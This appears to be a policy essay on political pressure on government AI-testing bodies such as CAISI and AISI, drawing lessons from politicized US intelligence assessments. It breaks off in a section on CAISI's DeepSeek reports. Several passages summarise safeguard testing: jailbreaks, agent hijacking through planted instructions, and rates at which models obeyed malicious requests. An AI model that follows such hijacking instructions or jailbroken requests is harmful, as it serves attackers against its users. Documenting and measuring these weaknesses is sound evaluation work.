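# Political Pressure and the Independence of Government AI Risk Assessments: Lessons from Intelligence

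## Politicized assessment and the bodies that assess AI risk

Several governments now run bodies that test AI models and report on the harm those models could do. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that the unit had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

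CAISI has continued to publish some work. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model in July and opened a draft on test methods to public comment in late November. Even so, the situation raises the question, in other countries as well as the United States, of what allows a government body to report findings its government does not want to hear.

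Intelligence agencies have faced that question for decades, and their successes and failures are unusually well documented. Governments have also set up fiscal councils, which forecast or check public finances independently of the finance ministry, and central banks with legal protection from ministers. In the United States, intelligence and AI are now also linked by personnel, since Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. He also became acting national cyber director in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

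### Politicization and analytic independence

Politicization means changing an assessment, or how it is released, to suit a policy or political interest instead of the evidence. The definition includes release because a ministry can mislead people even when every sentence in a report is true, for instance by withholding it until after a vote or publishing only the convenient parts.

In direct politicization, an official changes a finding, orders others to change it, or punishes those who reached it. This tends to leave traces, such as an edited draft, an email or a dismissal. In indirect politicization, analysts receive no order but adjust their findings to what they believe their superiors want, and they may hardly notice they are doing it. For example, an evaluator might have to choose between writing that a model "can" help an attacker and that it "may be able to". Both wordings are defensible,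 but she knows which one will cause trouble with her superiors. An investigator who later looks for an instruction will find none, because nobody gave the evaluator one.

The public complaints about CAISI mostly concern interference that might happen. The critics whom the Associated Press describes worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry, but they do not point to a finding that anyone changed. A new director was removed in April 2026, four days into the job according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His removal can hardly have been punishment for an assessment, since he had barely had time to oversee one. The remaining staff could still draw conclusions from it about what is safe to write, which is how indirect politicization would start.

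One way to distinguish politicization from other faults is to ask whether the same test results would have produced a different report under a minister with different plans. If so, the report is politicized. A report that would have been wrong under any minister reflects honest error, which is easy to make in AI evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), told the Associated Press that earlier test methods checked only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who checks only the booking can miss a serious mistake made along the way and write a reassuring report that is wrong, even if no one pressured them.

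A politicized assessment is hard to distinguish from an honest error from outside, because an honest error can also happen to please the government. The useful evidence is usually in the drafts, which can show what the evaluators first wrote, who changed it, and whether new data arrived before the change.

Politicization also differs from legitimate direction, in which a minister chooses what evaluators study and leaves the conclusions to them. She may tell a testing body to look at cyberattacks before chemical weapons, set a deadline, ask how the evaluators reached a conclusion and send them back to check a weak step. Elected governments pay for this work and have to set its priorities. A minister oversteps when she decides the result in advance or objects to a finding because it is inconvenient. Some cases are harder to classify. A minister who never asks about a certain danger will never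 receive an unwelcome answer about it, and after a fifth request to "check again," evaluators may conclude that she wants a different answer.

A government also doesn't politicize an assessment by ignoring it. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how bad a harm is, while risk management means deciding what to do about it, including how much of it to accept. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among senior officials, advisers and business leaders. Deciding this way may be poor risk management, but it leaves the assessment intact, and where the assessment is public, voters can compare it with what the government did.

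Analytic independence is the ability to choose methods, reach findings and report them without approval from those the findings affect. A body can have only part of this independence. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while it went on evaluating models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Findings also affect the company whose model is being tested, so a body free from ministerial control may still lack independence if a developer must approve its text.

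An independent assessment can still be wrong, and independence has drawbacks. Some of the people in the Associated Press's story argue that bringing CAISI's staff closer to the president could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because an independent body changes nothing if nobody in power listens to it.

### What an AI risk assessment consists of

The bodies that assess AI risk concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier moves quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so six months later anyone could download and run roughly what only a leading laboratory could offer in December.

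The GLM-5.2 report shows two of the main parts of an assessment. One is the capability test, in which evaluators run a model on a set of tasks and compare its results with those of other models. CAISI combined its results on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). A lead of *d* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10 to the power of *d*/400. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or about 91 percent, and a model 200 points above it has a chance of about 76 percent. CAISI gave 95 percent confidence intervals for its estimates.

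Such numbers are harder to distort than prose, but they depend on which tasks the evaluators include, and somebody has to explain them in words. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. A superior could leave readers with a different impression by changing that adverb without altering the data.

Raw ability is also an imperfect guide to danger. A model may answer hard chemistry questions without making a poisoner any more dangerous, if the same answers are in a library. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The direct method is to give the model to one group and only ordinary tools to a comparable group, then compare what the two achieve. That is slow and costly, and for weapons it has to use harmless stand-in tasks, so evaluators also rely on sets of test questions.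 FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such set, DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. The company Scale AI published it through a partnership with CAISI. Agreed methods are still in the making: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a first public draft until February 22. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

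The GLM-5.2 report also includes a safeguard test, which measures how well a model's protections hold up against people trying to get around them. Evaluators try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model processes while doing a task for someone else. CAISI's results were mixed, though GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against both than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. NIST cautioned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, however well they performed in the test. A summary that reported the good result without this caveat would badly mislead readers, even if every statement in it were true.

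Assessments also include forecasts, since ministers want to know what models will do next year as well as what they did last week. No experiment can settle a forecast in advance, which leaves more room for judgment and dispute. In December 2026 the White House and the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord jointly restated a government judgment about the security of cryptography. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes their statement that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The judgment may well be right, but it is also compatible with a threat that is immediate and narrow, or widespread and two years off. Readers need the underlying analysis to know which of these the government has ruled out.

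Finally, in expert synthesis, a panel reads the published research and reports which conclusions the research supports, how strongly, and where specialists disagree. Because the panel runs no tests of its own, it doesn't need access to a company's unreleased model, but it depends on the evidence others choose to publish.

Much of the testing is pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before a developer releases a model. The developer gives evaluators access to a version of the model, they report what they find, and the developer, or a government that has the power, decides whether to release, delay or change it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has worked this way for some time. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

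Much of the pressure comes from timing, because a finding that arrives before release can cost a company weeks of sales, while one that arrives a month later is mostly a publicity problem. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House has been asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release and does not plan to publish the details of its evaluation framework. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, the Director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges that classification keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that it also prevents the public from seeing where the threshold lies or whether officials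 apply it consistently.

### The bodies

Six bodies or standing projects come up repeatedly below. They differ most in whether they have a basis in law and whether they can compel companies to act.

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Host | Tests, advises or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK AI Security Institute; AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 | No statute of its own | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests and advises |
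| CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) | Announced November 2023 | No statute; duties not codified | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Tests and advises |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision; EU AI Act | European Commission | Enforces; can test models |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | Rules adopted March 2025 | EU AI Act | European Commission, supporting the AI Office | Advises; can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model |
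| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023; first full edition January 2025 | None; agreement among governments at a summit | Secretariat at AISI | Advises |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution | United Nations | Advises |

The two national institutes with the most hands-on testing experience, CAISI and AISI, have the weakest legal position. Transformer notes that nobody in the US government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and that AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. The laboratories deal with AISI voluntarily, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. If no statute establishes such a body, a minister can rename it, change its priorities or move its staff without asking the legislature. AISI has changed its name once and CAISI twice, and each dropped the word "safety"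 the first time.

The EU's AI Office can require information from companies and penalize them under the AI Act, but it is part of the European Commission, which is also responsible for the EU's industrial policy and trade relations.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network set up in 2024 that links institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026. Shared methods give some protection against political pressure, because an institute that tests the same model in the same way may notice if another government's assessment is oddly mild. This works only if both institutes have access to the model and can speak about what they found.

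### Three sources of pressure

Pressure on these bodies comes from political leaders, from AI companies and from competition between states.

Political leaders control an assessment body's money, appointments and permission to speak, and its findings can embarrass them over a policy they have already announced. They also disagree among themselves. Hindustan Times described a struggle over who should evaluate models behind the June instruction to CAISI. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more, other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence, and White House advisers including the venture capitalist David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. A testing body in that position has to guess what several officials want, and pleasing one may offend another.

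Companies hold the models and much of the expertise, and they lose money when a release slips. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from vendors they select. This overlooks the government tests described above, but those also depend on cooperation that a company can usually withdraw. The AI Office has been concerned with evaluators' qualifications as well as their motives, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what outside evaluators should have to show on both. Companies do not always push for less testing, however. OpenAI lobbied administration officials to preserve CAISI's power, and it had a plausible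 commercial reason, since analysts expected that national-security officials might slow releases they judged risky.

Competition between states gives a government reasons to doubt bad news about its own companies' models and to welcome bad news about a rival's. According to the Mint column, Trump explicitly dismissed calls for a slowdown that could let China gain ground. The same concern appears in CAISI's official tasks. In March 2026, NIST listed the unit's focus areas, which included supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking strategic competition with China (NIST, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A CAISI evaluator who finds a serious flaw in an American model therefore produces evidence that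 foreign regulators could use, while working for a unit that is supposed to guard against overregulation by them.

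## How political pressure reaches an intelligence assessment

Officials can apply pressure at every step of producing a US intelligence assessment. The process usually begins with a request from a policymaker. Analysts then weigh the evidence, write a draft and agree on the wording with other agencies before it goes to readers. On large questions, the National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), runs this process for all 18 agencies. The council's National Intelligence Estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint written judgments.

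### From the request to the reader

An official can avoid an unwelcome answer by making sure nobody works on the question. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the office that produced Global Trends, a long-range report on dangers such as pandemics and climate change. Her office said that the latest draft broke professional standards and promoted an agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities (Swanson, 2025, *Gabbard Axes Intel Report on Future US Threats*). The draft may have broken professional standards, but whether it fit the president's priorities has no bearing on whether it was accurate.

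Officials can also choose the evidence. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) recounts how the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans pushed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The public heard the fabricated claims of a source code-named Curveball, while the analysts' dissents stayed classified.

Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, describes interference in drafting from her time in Baghdad in March 2005. A general who was about to brief the president sat down at her laptop, changed "minimal progress" to "progress" and deleted a graph of rising attacks, and she printed the result for him. Curlee is a severe critic of the Trump administration, which she says fired her in 2025.

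When agencies coordinate on an assessment, the stronger party can impose its number on the rest. In 1967 General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, held down the estimate of enemy strength to show that the war was going well, over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The scale of the Tet Offensive a few months later showed that the estimate was too low.

A government can also weaken a finished assessment by releasing raw intelligence that appears to contradict it. In July 2026 the White House declassified raw reports to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the intelligence agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not try to affect the result. Curlee objects that the purpose of analysis is to check raw reports against other evidence, and nobody had yet done that with these.

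Finally, officials can punish the people who wrote an assessment, sometimes years later. Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials in August 2025, accusing them of politicizing and leaking intelligence. She offered no proof, according to Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI* (2026), and former officials saw the move partly as retaliation for a 2017 assessment.

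Pressure is hardest to prove at the two ends of this sequence. Officials are entitled to set priorities, declassify documents and replace staff, so an improper use of those powers looks much like a proper one. A general deleting a graph is easier to identify as pressure because the general has no good reason to do it.

### The dismissals of 2025

In late January 2025, Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, asked whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. The administration wanted to deport alleged members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. Curlee, who passed the request to the National Intelligence Council, writes that the request's wording nearly matched the Act's legal test. The council answered in late February that Venezuela's government most likely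 did not direct the gang.

*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a timeline of what followed, based on press reports. Trump invoked the act on March 15, and the New York Times reported on the assessment on March 20. On March 24, Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council's chairman to "rethink" it and deliver a new version by the end of the week. On April 3, Kent wrote that the text needed some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS," meaning Gabbard and the president.

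In a second memo, dated April 7, the analysts again found that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. They included a partial dissent from the FBI, whose analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate. The FBI based this view on interviews with detained migrants, and the memo's authors explained why most agencies distrusted those interviews.

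The government released the memo in response to an open records request. A week later Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office told the Associated Press that both opposed Trump but gave no examples. About a year later, Daily Sabah reported different reasons from an unnamed intelligence official, who cited a toxic workplace, documented in a staff survey, and a history of politicizing intelligence, but supplied no evidence.

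In the April 3 email, if it is genuine, Kent gave a political reason for the rewriting, so new evidence can't have been his only concern. A fresh look might still have been justified, because a month had passed since the first memo and analysts could draw on the interviews with migrants. ODNI called the New York Times' account of the emails "false and fabricated," and CSIS cautions that it is unclear which draft Kent meant.

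The dismissal of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), is harder to interpret. After the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, DIA analysts preliminarily estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. Trump had already called the program "completely and fully obliterated," and he rejected the estimate when it leaked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Kruse in August. The Pentagon offered no public explanation, according to Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025). People familiar with the decision cited only "loss of confidence," according to Strobel, Robertson and Lamothe's *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse*.

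The same day, Hegseth removed two other officers who had no reported connection with the estimate. An administration official told Strobel et al. that Kruse's position had been uncertain for months, partly because colleagues saw his agency as close to the previous head of the National Security Agency, whom Trump had fired. The estimate may therefore have been one of several reasons for Kruse's removal. Later analyses by US agencies and private experts found significant damage that fell short of obliteration.

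The lack of an explanation for why Kruse lost his job is itself harmful, because analysts may reasonably assume the worst and write more cautiously, even if that assumption is wrong.

### The review of the 2016 Russia assessment

Republicans also allege politicization, and their main example is the assessment of Russian interference that the agencies completed in December 2016, under President Obama. In May 2025 CIA Director John Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee, asked the agency's analysts to review how their predecessors had produced it. He released their review in July and said in a press release (CIA, 2025) that agency heads had created "a politically charged environment."

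The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) seriously criticizes how the assessment was produced. The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it formally with other agencies. The National Intelligence Council, which would normally have run the process, saw the final draft only hours before publication. One business day before the only coordination meeting, CIA Director John Brennan told his workforce that the agency heads already agreed on what Russia had intended. The agency heads also attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump and Russia, over the objections of the CIA's senior Russia specialists.

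The reviewers focused on the judgment that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and FBI had expressed high confidence in it, although it rested mainly on a single report. The reviewers considered the National Security Agency's moderate confidence more appropriate.

The reviewers nevertheless called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its analysis robust. The drafters consistently told them that they had not felt pressured toward particular conclusions. Curlee accepts several of the procedural criticisms but adds that the Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier upheld the assessment with support from both parties. The review therefore supports a charge of bad process and one overconfident judgment, but not the much more serious charge that officials invented the interference. It also shows how much a leader can influence a debate by announcing the consensus first.

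### The CIA and the council

The council's role has shrunk further since the dismissals. Around the November 2026 midterm elections, Reuters reported in *'Little lily pads'*, a story carried by The Straits Times, that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of Iran and Russia. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

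The CIA disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Liz Lyons, said the agency "participates fully" in the council's process. An ODNI official said the number of assessments remained close to its historical level. Another version of the story, Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, cites a US intelligence official who said the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months.

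According to Daily Sabah, the CIA's quarrel with Gabbard began soon after she took office in February 2025, when she tightened her control over the president's daily intelligence brief, which the CIA had long taken the lead in compiling. It worsened after she set up a task force in April. The CIA accused the group of bypassing the rules on sharing and declassifying intelligence, and ODNI officials replied that the CIA was blocking the group's access. Nobody in these reports claims that the CIA withdrew because it disliked a finding, but the effect on independence may still be serious. If agencies write separately instead of producing one document with their disagreements marked, a president can read whichever agency's assessment suits him, a danger that Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, described to Reuters.

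Two former officials and a current one also told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not name the topics, but if they are right, this self-censorship is indirect politicization.

### When leaders press hardest

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that leaders press hardest on intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face strong opposition at home. A leader who has made no commitment can ignore an unwelcome estimate or quietly change course. Once he has made one, changing course would damage his credibility, and his opponents can use a contradictory estimate against him. Curlee calls this process overselling, in which the leader exaggerates a threat to win support and then needs the analysis to match.

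Vietnam in 1967 fits well, since President Johnson was claiming progress in a war that more and more Americans opposed. The Venezuela case fits even better because of its timing. The council delivered its first memo in late February, but the reported pressure began only on March 24, nine days after Trump invoked the act and four days after the leak gave his critics an argument.

The bombing of Iran partly fits this pattern. Trump had committed himself by saying the strikes had "obliterated" their targets, and opponents used the DIA's estimate against him. But Hegseth could answer them without altering the estimate. He instead cited reports from the CIA, Israel and international bodies, according to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*.

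The war that began in 2026 is harder for Rovner's theory to explain. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, analysts had warned of regional dangers, including the vulnerability of the Strait of Hormuz, and the president went to war anyway. By that account, he ignored the analysts rather than distorting their work. Curlee thinks earlier punishments had already weakened the warnings. Rovner's defenders could reply that Trump did not need the agencies' support because his opponents were too weak to stop him, but the theory is useful only if someone can measure the opposition's strength beforehand.

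Rovner's theory also has trouble explaining pressure unrelated to a particular policy. The 2016 assessment came after the election, from an administration with weeks left in office, and much of the interference that the CIA's reviewers described came from agency heads. In 2026 the CIA retracted 19 finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health, and no single oversold policy explains these retractions. The theory seems better at predicting when a leader will pressure analysts over a specific estimate than at explaining a campaign against a workforce. Applied to AI, it suggests watching for pressure most closely after a minister has publicly declared a model safe or dangerous and met organized opposition.

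### Why analysts cannot simply keep their distance

Sherman Kent, who founded modern US intelligence analysis, wanted considerable distance between analysts and leaders to protect analysts from political pressure. But Robert Gates, a later CIA director, warned that policymakers would not read analysis detached from the questions they faced.

Richard Betts, a political scientist who has long studied intelligence failures, argues that analysis can't be useful to policy if it is completely separate from it. In his review of Rovner's book, he wrote that it is easy either to inform policymakers or to avoid pandering to them, but surprisingly hard to do both. To be useful, an analyst has to know which decision is coming and which options are open, and she will then also know which answer policymakers would welcome.

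The practical problem is telling proper questions from improper ones. CSIS considers it normal, even healthy, for a policymaker to ask analysts to revisit an old judgment. The warning signs are demands for a particular outcome and subtler pressure, such as mocking an analyst for missing something "obvious" or leaving her out of a meeting about changes.

In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, Betts suggests that keeping more assessments secret might reduce the conflict, because leaders would be calmer about dissent that their opponents could not read. He doubts that greater secrecy is achievable. The Venezuela and Iran cases give his suggestion some support, since both disputes flared up after leaks. But secrecy would also have hidden the Venezuela memo, and with it the evidence that the analysts had held to their conclusion.

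### Safeguards in law and rule

Congress responded to the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004), requires the director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations. The director must also name a person to whom analysts can complain about politicization. A 2022 law added a yearly report to Congress on such complaints, a requirement that expires in December 2027. In December 2025, Congress repealed a separate duty to brief its intelligence committees every year on reviews of finished intelligence.

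Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), turns the act's general terms into working rules. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine standards of method. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. They must also explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones, which makes it harder to change a conclusion without giving a reason.

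The directive also assigns numerical ranges to probability words. "Likely" and "probably" both mean 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Under this rule, CAISI's statement that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release would mean a 55 to 80 percent chance, and a superior who wanted a stronger word would have to defend a higher probability.

The analytic ombudsman hears complaints. Barry Zulauf, ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, describes the largest test of the post in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021). In late 2020, ombudsmen from three agencies brought him complaints about how officials were handling intelligence on Russian and Chinese threats to the US election. Zulauf and his deputy interviewed analysts and leaders and compared public statements with the written assessments. They then told Ratcliffe, then Director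 of National Intelligence, that he and others had violated the law and the directive. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket during the meeting. Ratcliffe let Zulauf's report go to Congress unchanged.

The episode shows that the ombudsman can act against superiors, but that doing so depended heavily on one man's nerve and another's restraint. The report is dated January 6, 2021, two months after the election in question. Curlee points out that the ombudsman still works inside the office that may be causing the problem, and she wants Congress to give the post direct access to its committees and protection from removal without notice. The standards can also serve as a pretext. Gabbard's office cited them against Global Trends, and the CIA's director justified retracting the 19 reports by saying that they were not objective, without offering any evidence, according to Curlee.

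The AI institutes, CAISI and AISI, lack even these imperfect protections. They have no statute of their own, so no comparable law requires their directors to keep findings independent of political considerations, gives their evaluators an ombudsman, or requires anyone to report complaints to legislators. Staff may be able to use departmental rules on scientific integrity or whistleblowing, but those rules cover many kinds of work and do not set standards for judging AI risk. The institutes could adopt much of Directive 203 without legislation, including its scale of probability words, but creating an ombudsman whom a minister could not easily remove would require a law.

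### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

AI evaluators and intelligence analysts have similar reasons to worry about their superiors. Both work for officials who may have staked their reputations on a particular answer, and both may need to write about evidence that the public cannot see. CAISI and AISI sit within departments that have policies to promote, and in this respect they resemble the DIA more than the CIA. Betts notes that the CIA has no parent policy department, so its analysts could traditionally contradict a policy department without damaging their careers, although he believes that protection has now gone.

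Outsiders can check AI tests more easily than intelligence assessments. Nobody outside a few governments could inspect the damage inside Iran's nuclear sites, but anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's measurements if CAISI has published its methods. Closed models are harder to check because the developer decides who may test them, and outsiders may receive a different version from the one the government examined.

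AI assessments cover a domestic industry that lobbies the government. AI companies can ask the Commerce Department to soften a memo, which an intelligence subject such as Tren de Aragua could not do. The companies also control evaluators' access to their models. The 2004 safeguards responded to failures inside government, so an institute that copied them exactly would still need rules about its dealings with developers.

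Events have so far tested few AI risk forecasts, whereas the Tet Offensive tested the 1967 figures within months. Forecasts of next year's test scores can soon be checked, but forecasts of a catastrophic attack are harder to check, because such attacks may be rare and a government that heeds the warning may prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. When a minister accuses an evaluator of alarmism, or a company's critics accuse her of complacency, she therefore has little record of accuracy to cite in her defense.

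## Overstating and understating AI risk

Threat inflation means stating a danger as greater than the evidence supports, and critics who call an AI evaluator alarmist are accusing her of it. Critics who call her complacent are accusing her of threat deflation, which means understating the danger or leaving it out. Both can be honest mistakes. But different people benefit from each, so knowing who has pressured an evaluator helps in guessing which way her report might be wrong.

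### Who gains from each error

Overstating AI risk can help an agency get money, because a frightening report is one of the better arguments an underfunded unit can bring to a legislature. CAISI gets $10 million a year and its British counterpart, AISI, about £66 million, according to the column in Mint.

AI companies can also gain from overstated risk, since a model dangerous enough to worry a government must be powerful. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15 percent in late November 2026 amid rumors that its AI had broken a widely used form of encryption. An established company may also want rules that burden its rivals. A hypothetical $5 million mandatory safety test would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it might force a start-up to give up.

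Officials competing with another country have a reason to call its products dangerous, because customers may then buy domestic ones. In 2025, CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned that relying on them was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

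Understating AI risk helps leaders and companies that don't want AI development delayed. Trump called fears about AI's risks a hoax in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers depend on, sided with him against a slowdown.

The same person or company can have reasons to overstate some claims about AI and understate others. An official who exaggerates China's progress gains an argument for playing down the risks of American models, because any delay would seem to let China catch up. A company may describe its new model as revolutionary to investors and as routine to regulators.

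### A worked example

Neither overstating nor understating AI risk is safe, as the following hypothetical numbers show.

Suppose that a government can completely prevent an AI-enabled attack by delaying a model. The delay causes a loss of 1 unit whether or not the attack would have happened, and the attack would cause a loss of 20 units. If the probability of the attack without a delay is *p*, doing nothing leads to an average loss of 20*p*. Delaying the model is therefore worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 5 percent.

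Now suppose that someone changes the evaluators' honest estimate before the government reads it:

| Honest estimate | Reported estimate | What the government does | Average cost | Average cost of the right decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% (deflated) | Nothing | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 6% (inflated) | Acts | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two distortions do equal damage here. Understating the risk leads the government to accept a danger it should have paid to remove, and overstating it leads the government to pay to remove a danger it should have accepted. A distortion that doesn't cross the threshold, such as reporting 30 percent instead of 8, doesn't change this decision, but it will make the evaluators less believable next time.

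Deflating a risk estimate can lose far more than inflating one, but that is no reason for an evaluator to lean toward high estimates, because the threshold for acting already accounts for it. Hiding a 50 percent danger loses 9 units on average, whereas inflation can never lose more than 1 unit, the loss from acting. The government acts at 5 percent, rather than waiting until the attack is more likely than not, because the attack would cause 20 times the loss that acting does.

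If the evaluator also doubles her estimates to be safe, the government will act when the true probability is only 2.5 percent. That would be the right threshold if the attack did 40 units of harm, but nobody elected her to decide how much a harm matters. Her padding would also mislead other readers. If each faces the same 20-unit harm, a hospital considering a precaution that costs 0.1 units has a threshold of 0.5 percent, and a ministry considering one that costs 5 units has a threshold of 25 percent. No single amount of padding suits both. Readers who discover the habit will discount every estimate, including those of evaluators who don't pad.

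Caution should therefore affect the threshold for action, which politicians set, and not the risk estimate. A government that wants to be more careful can act when the estimated risk is 3 percent and defend that choice to voters.

The division is less clear in practice because evaluators seldom have one exact probability. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 2 to 10 percent, an evaluator who reports only one end of the range in her summary effectively settles the decision. She can avoid this by reporting the whole range and her best guess, leaving the minister to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

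### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are an obvious place to look for overstated risk, because the unit's official tasks include supporting the adoption of American AI. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI tests these models under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which mandates federal evaluation of foreign AI systems.

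In its September 2025 report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The most striking differences were in security. When working as an agent, R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that hijacked it, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. When jailbroken, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

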